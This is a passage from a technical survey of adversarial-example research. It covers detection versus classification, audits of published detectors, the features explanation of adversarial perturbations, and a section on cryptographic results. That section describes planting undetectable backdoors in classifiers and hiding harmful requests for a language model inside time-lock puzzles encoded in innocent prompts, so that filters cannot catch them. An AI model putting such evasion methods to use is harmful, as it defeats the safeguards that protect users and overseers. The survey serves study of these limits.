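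This detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier is correct but not robust. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, for example, scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. A detector built from it would work for perturbations of up to 16/255 but would reject at least 20% of natural images even though the network labels them correctly.

### Data and computation

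The search makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can take nine values within 4/255 of the original, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A search that follows the detector's gradients, as attackers do, might find an accepted image much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to. So detection could still take much less computation than classification.

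Detection can't need much less training data than correct classification, because the construction uses the detector as trained and adds computation only when labelling an image. Tramèr thinks data matters most. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for a simple artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors occur on new images. If extra computation doesn't make up for missing data, a detector with a very high score implies an equally surprising advance in classification.

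Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether this premise is true. Bartoldson and colleagues' result somewhat weakens it, because they trained on synthetic images, which require computation rather than new photographs. But they used that computation for training, whereas the classifier built from a detector uses its extra computation only when it labels an image, and Tramèr expects this to help less.

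He illustrates the check with two imaginary claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Defence B can also reject inputs, and its claimed robust accuracy is 90% at 8/255. Researchers would doubt the claim for defence A, because the best classifier trained without outside data at the time scored about 79% at 4/255. Defence B deserves the same doubt, even though it might seem more believable, because it implies that a classifier as good as defence A exists.

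### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers did not report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated it from the figures they gave:

$$A_{\text{det}}(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ 1-\big(\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}+\text{error on natural images}\big).$$

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. The estimate is conservative because an image that causes two kinds of error is counted twice. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) published a detector for CIFAR-10, used with a classifier that gets 5% of natural images wrong. At an L2 distance of 4, the detector misses at most 19% of adversarial images and wrongly flags at most 20% of natural ones. That leaves a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%, which implies a classifier that scores 56% at a distance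 of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10%.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published figures implied a classifier more robust than the best one in his comparison. Three of the 12 come from groups whose methods Carlini and Wagner had already evaded in 2017: Grosse and colleagues, Feinman and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel. Another, by Ma and colleagues (2018), uses local intrinsic dimensionality. This estimates how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The table also includes detectors by Miller and colleagues (2019) and Yu and colleagues (2019). The two exceptions are by Roth and colleagues (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019).

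| Detector | Images | Limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
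| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Tramèr describes all 12 claims as far beyond the state of the art, but the gaps for Yu et al., Grosse et al. and Feinman et al. are only 2, 4 and 7 percentage points, which a modest improvement in classifiers could close. The other nine gaps range from 11 to 74 points.

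The claim behind the largest gap can't be right, because its limit of 8.9 on MNIST is well above the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace the image with a natural image of another digit, which no detector can reject without also rejecting natural images.

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that took no account of the detector, and treated the results as if they covered every attack. A few tried an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak to reveal the worst case. According to Tramèr, later tests completely broke many of these detectors. He cites Carlini and Wagner's tests and a 2020 paper in which he, Carlini, Brendel and Madry re-examined 13 defences.

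Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit can succeed, so weak attacks can't inflate their scores. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The classifier scores 39% at 4/255, and the detector scores 37% at 8/255. When both limits are doubled, the classifier scores 33% and the detector scores 32%. These results closely match the factor of two, but they come from only one pair of defences.

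A factor of two in distance is still a useful gain. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison scores 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so a detector that scored 79% at 8/255 against an attacker who knows how it works would be well worth having.

### FeatureLens and the attackers it faced

Researchers still publish detectors without testing them against such an attacker. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each image to 51 measurements. Nine describe how much fine and coarse detail the image contains, and 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions. The other three measure edges, texture and the image's distance from a reference set of natural images. A small standard classifier uses these measurements to decide whether the image is adversarial. The detector never examines the network under attack, so it can protect any network.

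Yang and colleagues tested the detector against the fast gradient sign method, a repeated version of that method called PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. On test sets with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, its accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when it had trained on the same attack, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when it had trained on a different one. They also tried images designed to make a vision-language model, which reads both pictures and text, answer harmful requests. Accuracy on these rose from 86.82% with a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel to 98.20% with no limit.

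All these attackers tried to fool a classifier or a vision-language model, not the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, they had zero knowledge of the detector. The results show that the measurements carry over from one standard attack to another, which is useful against someone who downloads an attack and runs it unchanged. An informed attacker could try to change the label while keeping all 51 measurements close to their original values. Yang and colleagues report no such attack, so it is unclear how large the perturbation would have to be.

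Their theoretical argument that the detector should work doesn't address this attacker. Their first theorem says that the distance between two images' measurements is at least the difference in two of those measurements. This is true of any pair of images, and it doesn't stop an attacker from making the difference tiny. Their second theorem constructs a straight boundary between one natural image and its altered copy. Such a boundary exists between any two distinct points, but a detector needs a single boundary that works for all images.

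Tramèr's check also suggests that the measured error rates would rise under an adaptive attack. An accuracy of 86.82% on a balanced test set means that the false positive and false negative rates add up to about 26%. Suppose the detector protected an ImageNet classifier that gets 20% of natural images wrong, and the same error rates held for every attack at 16/255. The robust accuracy with detection would be at least 54%, which implies that a classifier exists that scores 54% at 8/255. The ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's audit scored 30% at the smaller limit of 5/255. The comparison is rough, because these images targeted a vision-language model and classifiers may have improved since 2022.

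### Cryptographic limits

Tramèr's proof relates detection to classification but doesn't show that either is impossible. Some researchers have used cryptography to prove that no efficient algorithm can perform certain kinds of detection, at least on models built to defeat detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study hidden tampering with a classifier. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender who can't detect a bad input can still answer it correctly. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters for language models.

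Most of these results, like the security of encryption, rest on the assumption that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The weakest assumption in the table is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

| Source | Result | Task | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | A backdoor in any classifier, hidden from anyone who can only query it | Classification | One-way functions |
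| Goldwasser and colleagues | A backdoor in certain simple networks, hidden even from someone who has the weights and training data | Classification | Hardness of lattice problems or of the planted clique problem, depending on the network |
| Gluch and Goldwasser | Detection is possible exactly when mitigation is | Classification | None |
| Gluch and Goldwasser | A task that allows mitigation but not detection | Generation | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs and strongly unforgeable signatures |
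| Ball and colleagues | A language model that no much faster prompt filter can protect | Generation | Time-lock puzzles |
| Ball and colleagues | A language model that no efficient prompt filter can protect, if the attacker has a key that matches the model's | Generation | One-way functions for a secret key, public-key encryption for a public one |
| Ball and colleagues | Harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones | Generation | Time-lock puzzles |

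**Tampered classifiers.** Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier has added a routine that checks whether one part of an application is a valid digital signature of the rest, and approves the loan if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature, which they do by changing a few minor digits in the application. Nobody else can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, so testing the classifier's answers does not reveal the tampering.

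Someone who reads the code might still notice the routine. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor in networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random numbers. The supplier follows the agreed training method exactly, but draws these numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then changes the answer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish these weights from weights drawn without the pattern, even with full access to the network. Someone who saw both an altered input and its original could recover the key by subtracting the original.

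These theorems are about detecting a tampered model, and they don't show that altered inputs are always undetectable. In the signature version, anyone with the public verification key can recognise an altered input, although they can't create one. The theorems also don't explain ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker can find without a key.

Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest supplier could produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from these, but that has an adversarial example next to every input. A customer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't establish robustness by testing the finished model.

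A defender may be able to remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, which works if the noise is larger than the attacker's perturbation. The defender has to know how large that perturbation can be, and too much noise makes the answers useless. But *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives cases in which a defender who can only query a corrupted model gains nothing over learning the task again from random examples. In these cases the correct answers follow no pattern, so knowing the answer for one input doesn't help with any other.

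**Detection and mitigation.** Under Gluch and Goldwasser's definitions, detection requires the defender to flag every input that the model gets wrong. Mitigation lets the defender replace the model's answer, but the final answer must be right for every input the defender doesn't flag.

For classification, a defender who can detect adversarial examples can also mitigate them, and vice versa. A defender with a good detector can return the model's label whenever the detector raises no flag. A defender who can mitigate can flag any input whose substitute label differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the substitute is right, the model must be wrong. Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one requires no slow search and no limit on the perturbation, because a mitigating defender may still flag inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always return a label. The result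 therefore doesn't show that detection is as hard as classifying every input correctly.

Comparing outputs doesn't work for generation, because two different outputs can both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task with a provable gap between detection and mitigation. Its questions have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to roughly level K. The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to the model as the next question until the model fails, which takes on the order of √K steps. The attacker then encrypts the question that the model couldn't answer.

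Half of the ordinary questions in this task are also encrypted, so a detector can't tell that this one is unusually hard. The encryption allows computation on a question without decrypting it, so a defender can still answer it. The defender uses on the order of √K fresh examples to build a slightly stronger model, which can answer the hardest question the attacker could have extracted. With K = 10,000, that is about 100 examples, ignoring constant factors. The task is highly artificial, but it shows that for generation, proving that detection is impossible doesn't rule out every defence.

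**Filters for language models.** Ball and colleagues consider prompts that lead a language model to produce harmful output. These prompts need not be small changes to a harmless one, so they are a broader category than adversarial examples. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly, and extra processors don't help because each step needs the previous result.

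The attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, or even tell that the prompt contains one. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter has to be faster to be worth using, since otherwise its owner could use the filter's model instead of the untrusted one.

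Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some language model that such a filter can't protect. They concede that the model they construct is contrived, because it looks for puzzles and follows the instructions inside them, but they argue that contrived attacks in cryptography have often become practical later. The theorem doesn't apply to every language model, and it doesn't show how often filters fail on models in use.

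Ball and colleagues' result on output filters covers even filters that run for longer than the model. For any language model, they construct another with a similar running time whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs. They also construct the standard of harm as part of the proof, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. The result therefore doesn't cover harms that a filter can easily recognise, and they say an output filter for those is trivial to build.

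## Are adversarial perturbations made of real patterns in the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial perturbations consist, at least in part, of patterns that really do predict the label. Earlier work had tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the large number of dimensions in an image or by chance irregularities in the training set. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict labels, including patterns too faint for people to see. On this account, an attacker who turns a "cat" into a "dog" replaces faint patterns typical of cats with faint patterns typical of dogs. The classifier gets the image wrong because it relies on real evidence that a small change can reverse. Networks trained on similar images would probably pick up similar patterns,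 which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature can measure how furry an animal looks, or the strength of a texture that nobody would notice. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

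A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average is high if the feature tracks the label well. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still tracks the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma .$$

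A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It helps classify natural inputs, but an attacker can perturb them so that it indicates the wrong class on average.

Suppose each input has only two numerical features. Cats (y = +1) average 1 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second, and dogs (y = −1) average −1 and −0.2. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The table compares the two features when an attacker can change either one by 0.3.

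| Feature | Accuracy if used alone | Usefulness on natural inputs | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 84.1% | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Second number | 97.7% | 0.89 | −0.45 |

The second number is the better guide to natural inputs because it varies much less within each class, even though the two classes are closer together on it. But an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.3 can move the second from 0.2 to −0.1, which is on the dogs' side of zero, but can only lower the first from 1 to 0.7. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the limit people choose for the attacker. With a limit of 0.1, the second feature would count as robust too.

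### Why ordinary training uses both kinds

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and returns the sign of the total. The simplest training loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative of the average agreement between that total and the label. If the two classes are equally common, the constant drops out:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_{f} w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]\;=\;-\sum_f w_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big].$$

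A feature affects this loss only through its usefulness. In the example, an extra unit of weight lowers the loss by 0.89 if placed on the second feature, but by only 0.71 if placed on the first. The formula doesn't measure what a perturbation could do, so ordinary training does not favour the robust feature. Adversarial training uses the worst-case loss instead. For a classifier that relied on the second feature alone, each unit of weight would then raise the loss by 0.45.

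The two-number example is an instance of a model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The learner estimates the class mean μ and the variances Σ, and picks the more probable class for each input:

$$\hat y=\operatorname{sign}\big(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\tfrac{1}{1}\,x_1+\tfrac{0.2}{0.01}\,x_2\Big)=\operatorname{sign}(x_1+20x_2).$$

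With the first number alone, the classifier is right 84.1% of the time. Adding the second raises its accuracy to 98.7% but cuts the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary from 1 to 5/√401, or about 0.25. An attacker who can move an input by an L2 distance of 0.3 lowers the two-number classifier's accuracy to about 33%, but the one-number classifier's only to 76%.

Ilyas and colleagues trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The classifier in effect counts in standard deviations. A change of 0.25 is two and a half standard deviations for the second number, but only a quarter of one for the first. The attacker's limit treats both changes as equal. For an attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for distance, they prove that the extra loss on d numbers with variances s₁ to s_d is

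$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac{1}{C s_i-1}\Big)^2-\,d .$$

For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 200, variances of 1 and 0.01 give an extra loss of 3.01, while two variances of 0.505 give 0.04.

A second theorem describes what adversarial training does to the classifier, in a slightly simplified version of the problem. The learner finds the same means as before but behaves as though the data were more spread out. It replaces each variance s with

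$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where 1/λ grows with the size of the attack. If 1/λ is 0.1, the variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, nearly fourteen times its true value. The weight on the second number falls from 20 times the weight on the first to 1.7 times. The boundary is now 0.67 from the class mean instead of 0.25, but accuracy on natural inputs drops from 98.7% to about 91%. The classifier has given up some accurate evidence because it was fragile.

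This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one instead. Results on Gaussian data also may not hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that on a simple Gaussian task, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data, but this doesn't happen on the photographs in CIFAR-10.

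### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

The Gaussian model shows that useful, non-robust features are possible. To find out whether photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them from the CIFAR-10 training images:

1. They trained a network adversarially. The activations g(x) in its last hidden layer are the only features it uses to choose a label for an image x.
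2. For each training image x, they took a second training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps, to bring its activations as close as possible to g(x).
3. They gave the rebuilt image the label of x.
4. They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, and tested it on the unmodified test set.

The random starting image matters because Ilyas and colleagues can't list all the features that the robust network ignores, so they can't delete them directly. Any such feature in the rebuilt image should come from the starting image, which is unrelated to the label, so a new network should learn nothing useful from that feature. As a control, they rebuilt a second training set the same way from an ordinary network's activations. They also repeated both versions starting from random noise.

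| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
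| The same, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The networks in the third and fourth rows never trained on an adversarial example, yet they withstood about half of the attacks at the smaller limit. A weak attack could also explain this, so Ilyas and colleagues tried several stronger ones, with up to 2,500 steps. None lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. New networks with a different design from the original gave the same results, so the rebuilt images probably don't just encode the original network's weights.

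These networks are still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At the limit of 0.25, the network trained on images rebuilt from noise scored 77.33% on its own training images, 62.49% on new images rebuilt the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

The result counts against explanations that blame a component of ordinary training. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that only the images changed, while the network's design and training algorithm stayed the same. Those two components therefore can't be enough on their own to make a network vulnerable. But rebuilding the images required an adversarially trained network, so the experiment doesn't provide a way to get robustness without adversarial training.

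### Training on images that look mislabelled

The first experiment removes non-robust features. In the second, Ilyas and colleagues tried to leave a new network with nothing else to learn from:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class t and searched for a small perturbation that made the network classify the image as t.
3. They stored the perturbed image with t as its label.
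4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and tested it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

An altered photograph of a cat might now have the label "dog". A person still sees a cat, so the label looks like a mistake. The L2 limit for the perturbations was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). Spread evenly across an image, a perturbation at either limit would shift each colour value by about 2 of the 255 steps of brightness.

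Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, every class, including the correct one, is equally likely to be the target, so the image's visible content gives no information about its new label. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class in the list, so all images of one class receive the same wrong label.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
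|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is less simple for Restricted ImageNet, because 118 of its 203 original categories are kinds of dog. If the test images follow the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%. Neither relabelled training set would lead a network to do that, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and fixed targets give the many dog images another class's label.

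The new networks scored far above chance on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the perturbations must contain something that also helps to classify natural images. Engstrom and colleagues explain this by contrast with a faulty network that gives weight to a pattern unconnected with cats or dogs in natural images. An attacker could still fool that network by adding or removing the pattern, and a new network could still learn to associate the pattern with the label "dog". But the pattern would be useless on ordinary photographs, so the new network would do no better than chance on the test set.

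### Why fixed targets are the harder test

In the random version, the new network may also be able to learn from small shifts in robust features. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can move the feature slightly towards the target class. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a single feature that is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1.

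With random targets, half of the cats get the label "cat", and the attack raises their feature to 1.1. The other half get the label "dog", and their feature falls to 0.9. Dogs labelled "dog" end up at −1.1, and dogs labelled "cat" at −0.9. Images labelled "cat" therefore average 0.1, and images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network can learn from this small difference that a high value means "cat", and it will then classify every natural image correctly. It has learned a robust feature from a data set that was supposed to have no useful ones.

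With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a value of 0.9 on the robust feature, while every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of −0.9. A network that uses this feature learns that a high value means "dog", so it misclassifies every natural image. Robust features now lower the test score, so correct answers must come from features that the perturbation reversed.

A network trained on the fixed-target set could learn to label images "dog" either because they look like cats or because they contain the faint dog patterns. Both rules fit the training set. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, where the visible shape and the faint patterns both belong to a cat, the first rule gives "dog" and the second correctly gives "cat".

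Ilyas and colleagues scored the network twice, once against the correct labels and once against labels shifted by one class. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. That network's predictions hardly change under perturbations this small, so the perturbations shouldn't contain strong evidence for the target class.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
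|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible shapes when the perturbations were made for the ordinary network, even though the shapes predicted its training labels perfectly. When they were made for the robust network, it mostly learned the shapes, along with their wrong labels. With random targets, the robust network's perturbations gave a score of 25.2%, well above chance. Small shifts in robust features probably explain some of that score, so the 63.3% from the ordinary network's perturbations may slightly overstate what non-robust features contribute.

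The fixed version also makes up for a weakness in the formal definitions. Under them, a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely by combining a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The perturbation would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn the useful part with the wrong label. It would then score poorly on normal images, so features of this kind can't account for the 43.7%.

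### How well the result has held up

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two researchers who were sceptical of these results at first, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reimplemented the relabelling experiment and got the same outcome. Goh repeated both versions of the experiment for L2 perturbations. Nakkiran repeated the fixed version for L2 and L∞ perturbations and found that it worked easily under many different settings. None of the researchers in that discussion reported a failed replication.

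Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new test images that Recht and colleagues had collected separately. They wanted to check that the patterns weren't a quirk of the CIFAR-10 test set, which was more likely if they had indirectly tuned their networks to it. The network trained with random targets scored 55%, and the one trained with fixed targets scored 44%, about the same as on the original test set. The patterns the networks learned from the perturbations were therefore also present in photographs that hadn't been used to make the perturbations.

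Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five sets of small medical images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. The new networks' balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, was well above chance on all five sets. It was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would score 50%. Because they used only random targets, small shifts in robust features may have contributed to these scores.

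Mouton and colleagues also measured how much these features matter to networks that have both kinds available. On PathMNIST, an ordinary network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. When they degraded the test images with noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. Most of the networks trained only on perturbations fell to slightly above chance. So the patterns do predict labels, but only when new images closely resemble the training images.

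Ilyas and colleagues claim that real but fragile patterns in the data cause some of a network's vulnerability, and that this part would remain if every other fault were removed. They don't blame the data alone, since some network designs may be unable to learn a fragile pattern that the data contain. Their claim is narrower than their title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggests. They say in a footnote that vulnerability may also have other causes, and Engstrom and colleagues later listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't directly use non-robust features.

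### Why a network learns faint patterns first

If photographs contain both robust and fragile features, a network could in principle classify them by the robust ones alone. The simple loss explains why training doesn't avoid fragile features, but not why they dominate. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, offer an explanation based on how quickly a network learns each kind.

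They model an image as a collection of patches. Each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, and every patch contains one or the other, plus random noise:

$$x_p=\alpha_p\,u+\text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_p=\beta_p\,v+\text{noise}.$$

The robust feature is strong but appears in only a few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature appears in most patches but is about as weak as the noise, so a person can't see it. The attacker can change a patch enough to erase the weak feature, but not the strong one.

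Li and Li analyse a network with two layers, whose units respond to a weak input in proportion to its cube. Let A measure how much of the robust feature the network has learned, and B how much of the non-robust one. Both start close to zero, and early in training each step changes them by roughly

$$\Delta A\ \propto\ A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha_p^3,\qquad \Delta B\ \propto\ B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta_p^3 .$$

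The growth depends on the sum of the cubed strengths over all patches. In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature (A) and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one (B), so B grows faster. Growth also depends on the square of what the network has already learned, so the gap widens quickly. If A and B start equal and follow these rules exactly, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then classifies the training images correctly and the loss is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more. If the robust patch had strength 3, its sum would be 3³ = 27, and A would grow faster than B.

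For images of this kind, Li and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network with high accuracy on new images and almost none under attack. Their attack replaces the faint feature of the correct class with that of another class, without changing the robust patches. They also prove that a robust solution with almost no training error exists, so training doesn't reach it only because of the order in which the network learns features.

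Adversarial training starts in the same way, but once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack can cancel it, and B stops growing. In the simulation, the attacker's limit is 1.2, which is more than the non-robust strength of 1 but less than the robust strength of 2. The attack can weaken the robust feature to 0.8 but can't remove it, so A keeps growing. The simulated network had no robustness for about 150 of the 1,000 rounds of training, and then began to learn the robust feature.

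Li and Li also looked for this order on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They rebuilt one set of images from the features of ordinary networks and another from those of adversarially trained networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then tested a new network on both sets as it trained. Under ordinary training, the new network mainly learned to classify the set rebuilt from ordinary networks, which contains the non-robust features. This is partly to be expected, since those images match the features of another network trained the same way.

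The theory assumes that non-robust features are dense enough for a network to learn them over robust ones. Li and Li build this density into their images but do not measure it in photographs. They also analyse only two-layer networks and single-step attacks, and leave deeper networks and stronger attacks to future work. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to "student" networks that learn from a robust "teacher" network, and describes how the teacher can make the student less robust.

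### What a detector could still look for

If a perturbation consists of real evidence for a class, a detector can't find it by looking for patterns that are absent from ordinary images. The faint dog patterns in an altered photograph of a cat also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs, where they help the classifier give the right answer. A detector that rejected every image containing them would reject those photographs too. This would explain Carlini and Wagner's finding that altered CIFAR-10 images usually had a higher density than the originals, since the attack adds patterns that the network treats as typical of the new class.

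The combination of a visible cat with faint dog patterns is still unusual. In the two-number example, the shortest perturbation that takes an average cat to the boundary moves it from (1, 0.2) to about (0.99, −0.05). The first number is typical of a cat and the second is within the normal range for a dog, but the combination is rare. Fewer than 5% of natural inputs are as far from both class means, measured in standard deviations. A detector given the exact two bell curves could flag such inputs with few false alarms. Nobody knows the equivalent distribution for photographs. To identify the conflict there, a detector would have to recognise the cat reliably despite the perturbation, as a robust classifier does. Tramèr's proof leads to a similar conclusion without assuming anything about features.

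The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain evidence for the target class, but it doesn't rule out that they contain other things too. An attack may also leave traces like those some early detectors picked up, though an attacker who knows about them can try to avoid them while keeping the part of the perturbation that changes the label.

Even if a detector could separate the two kinds of evidence, they would conflict in some natural images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unaltered images of the ImageNet validation set. With ResNet-50, a standard design, only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. A detector that flagged every disagreement between these two networks would flag at least 14% of the natural images.

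Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2,140 errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. When they removed the finest detail from these images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But they had selected images that this network got wrong, so almost any change could correct some borderline cases, and two separately trained networks will disagree on some images anyway. Transplanting the fine detail onto other images that both networks had classified correctly transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The misleading detail therefore depends on the rest of the image, and a detector couldn't search for it as a fixed pattern.

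## Are some adversarial examples only faults of one model?

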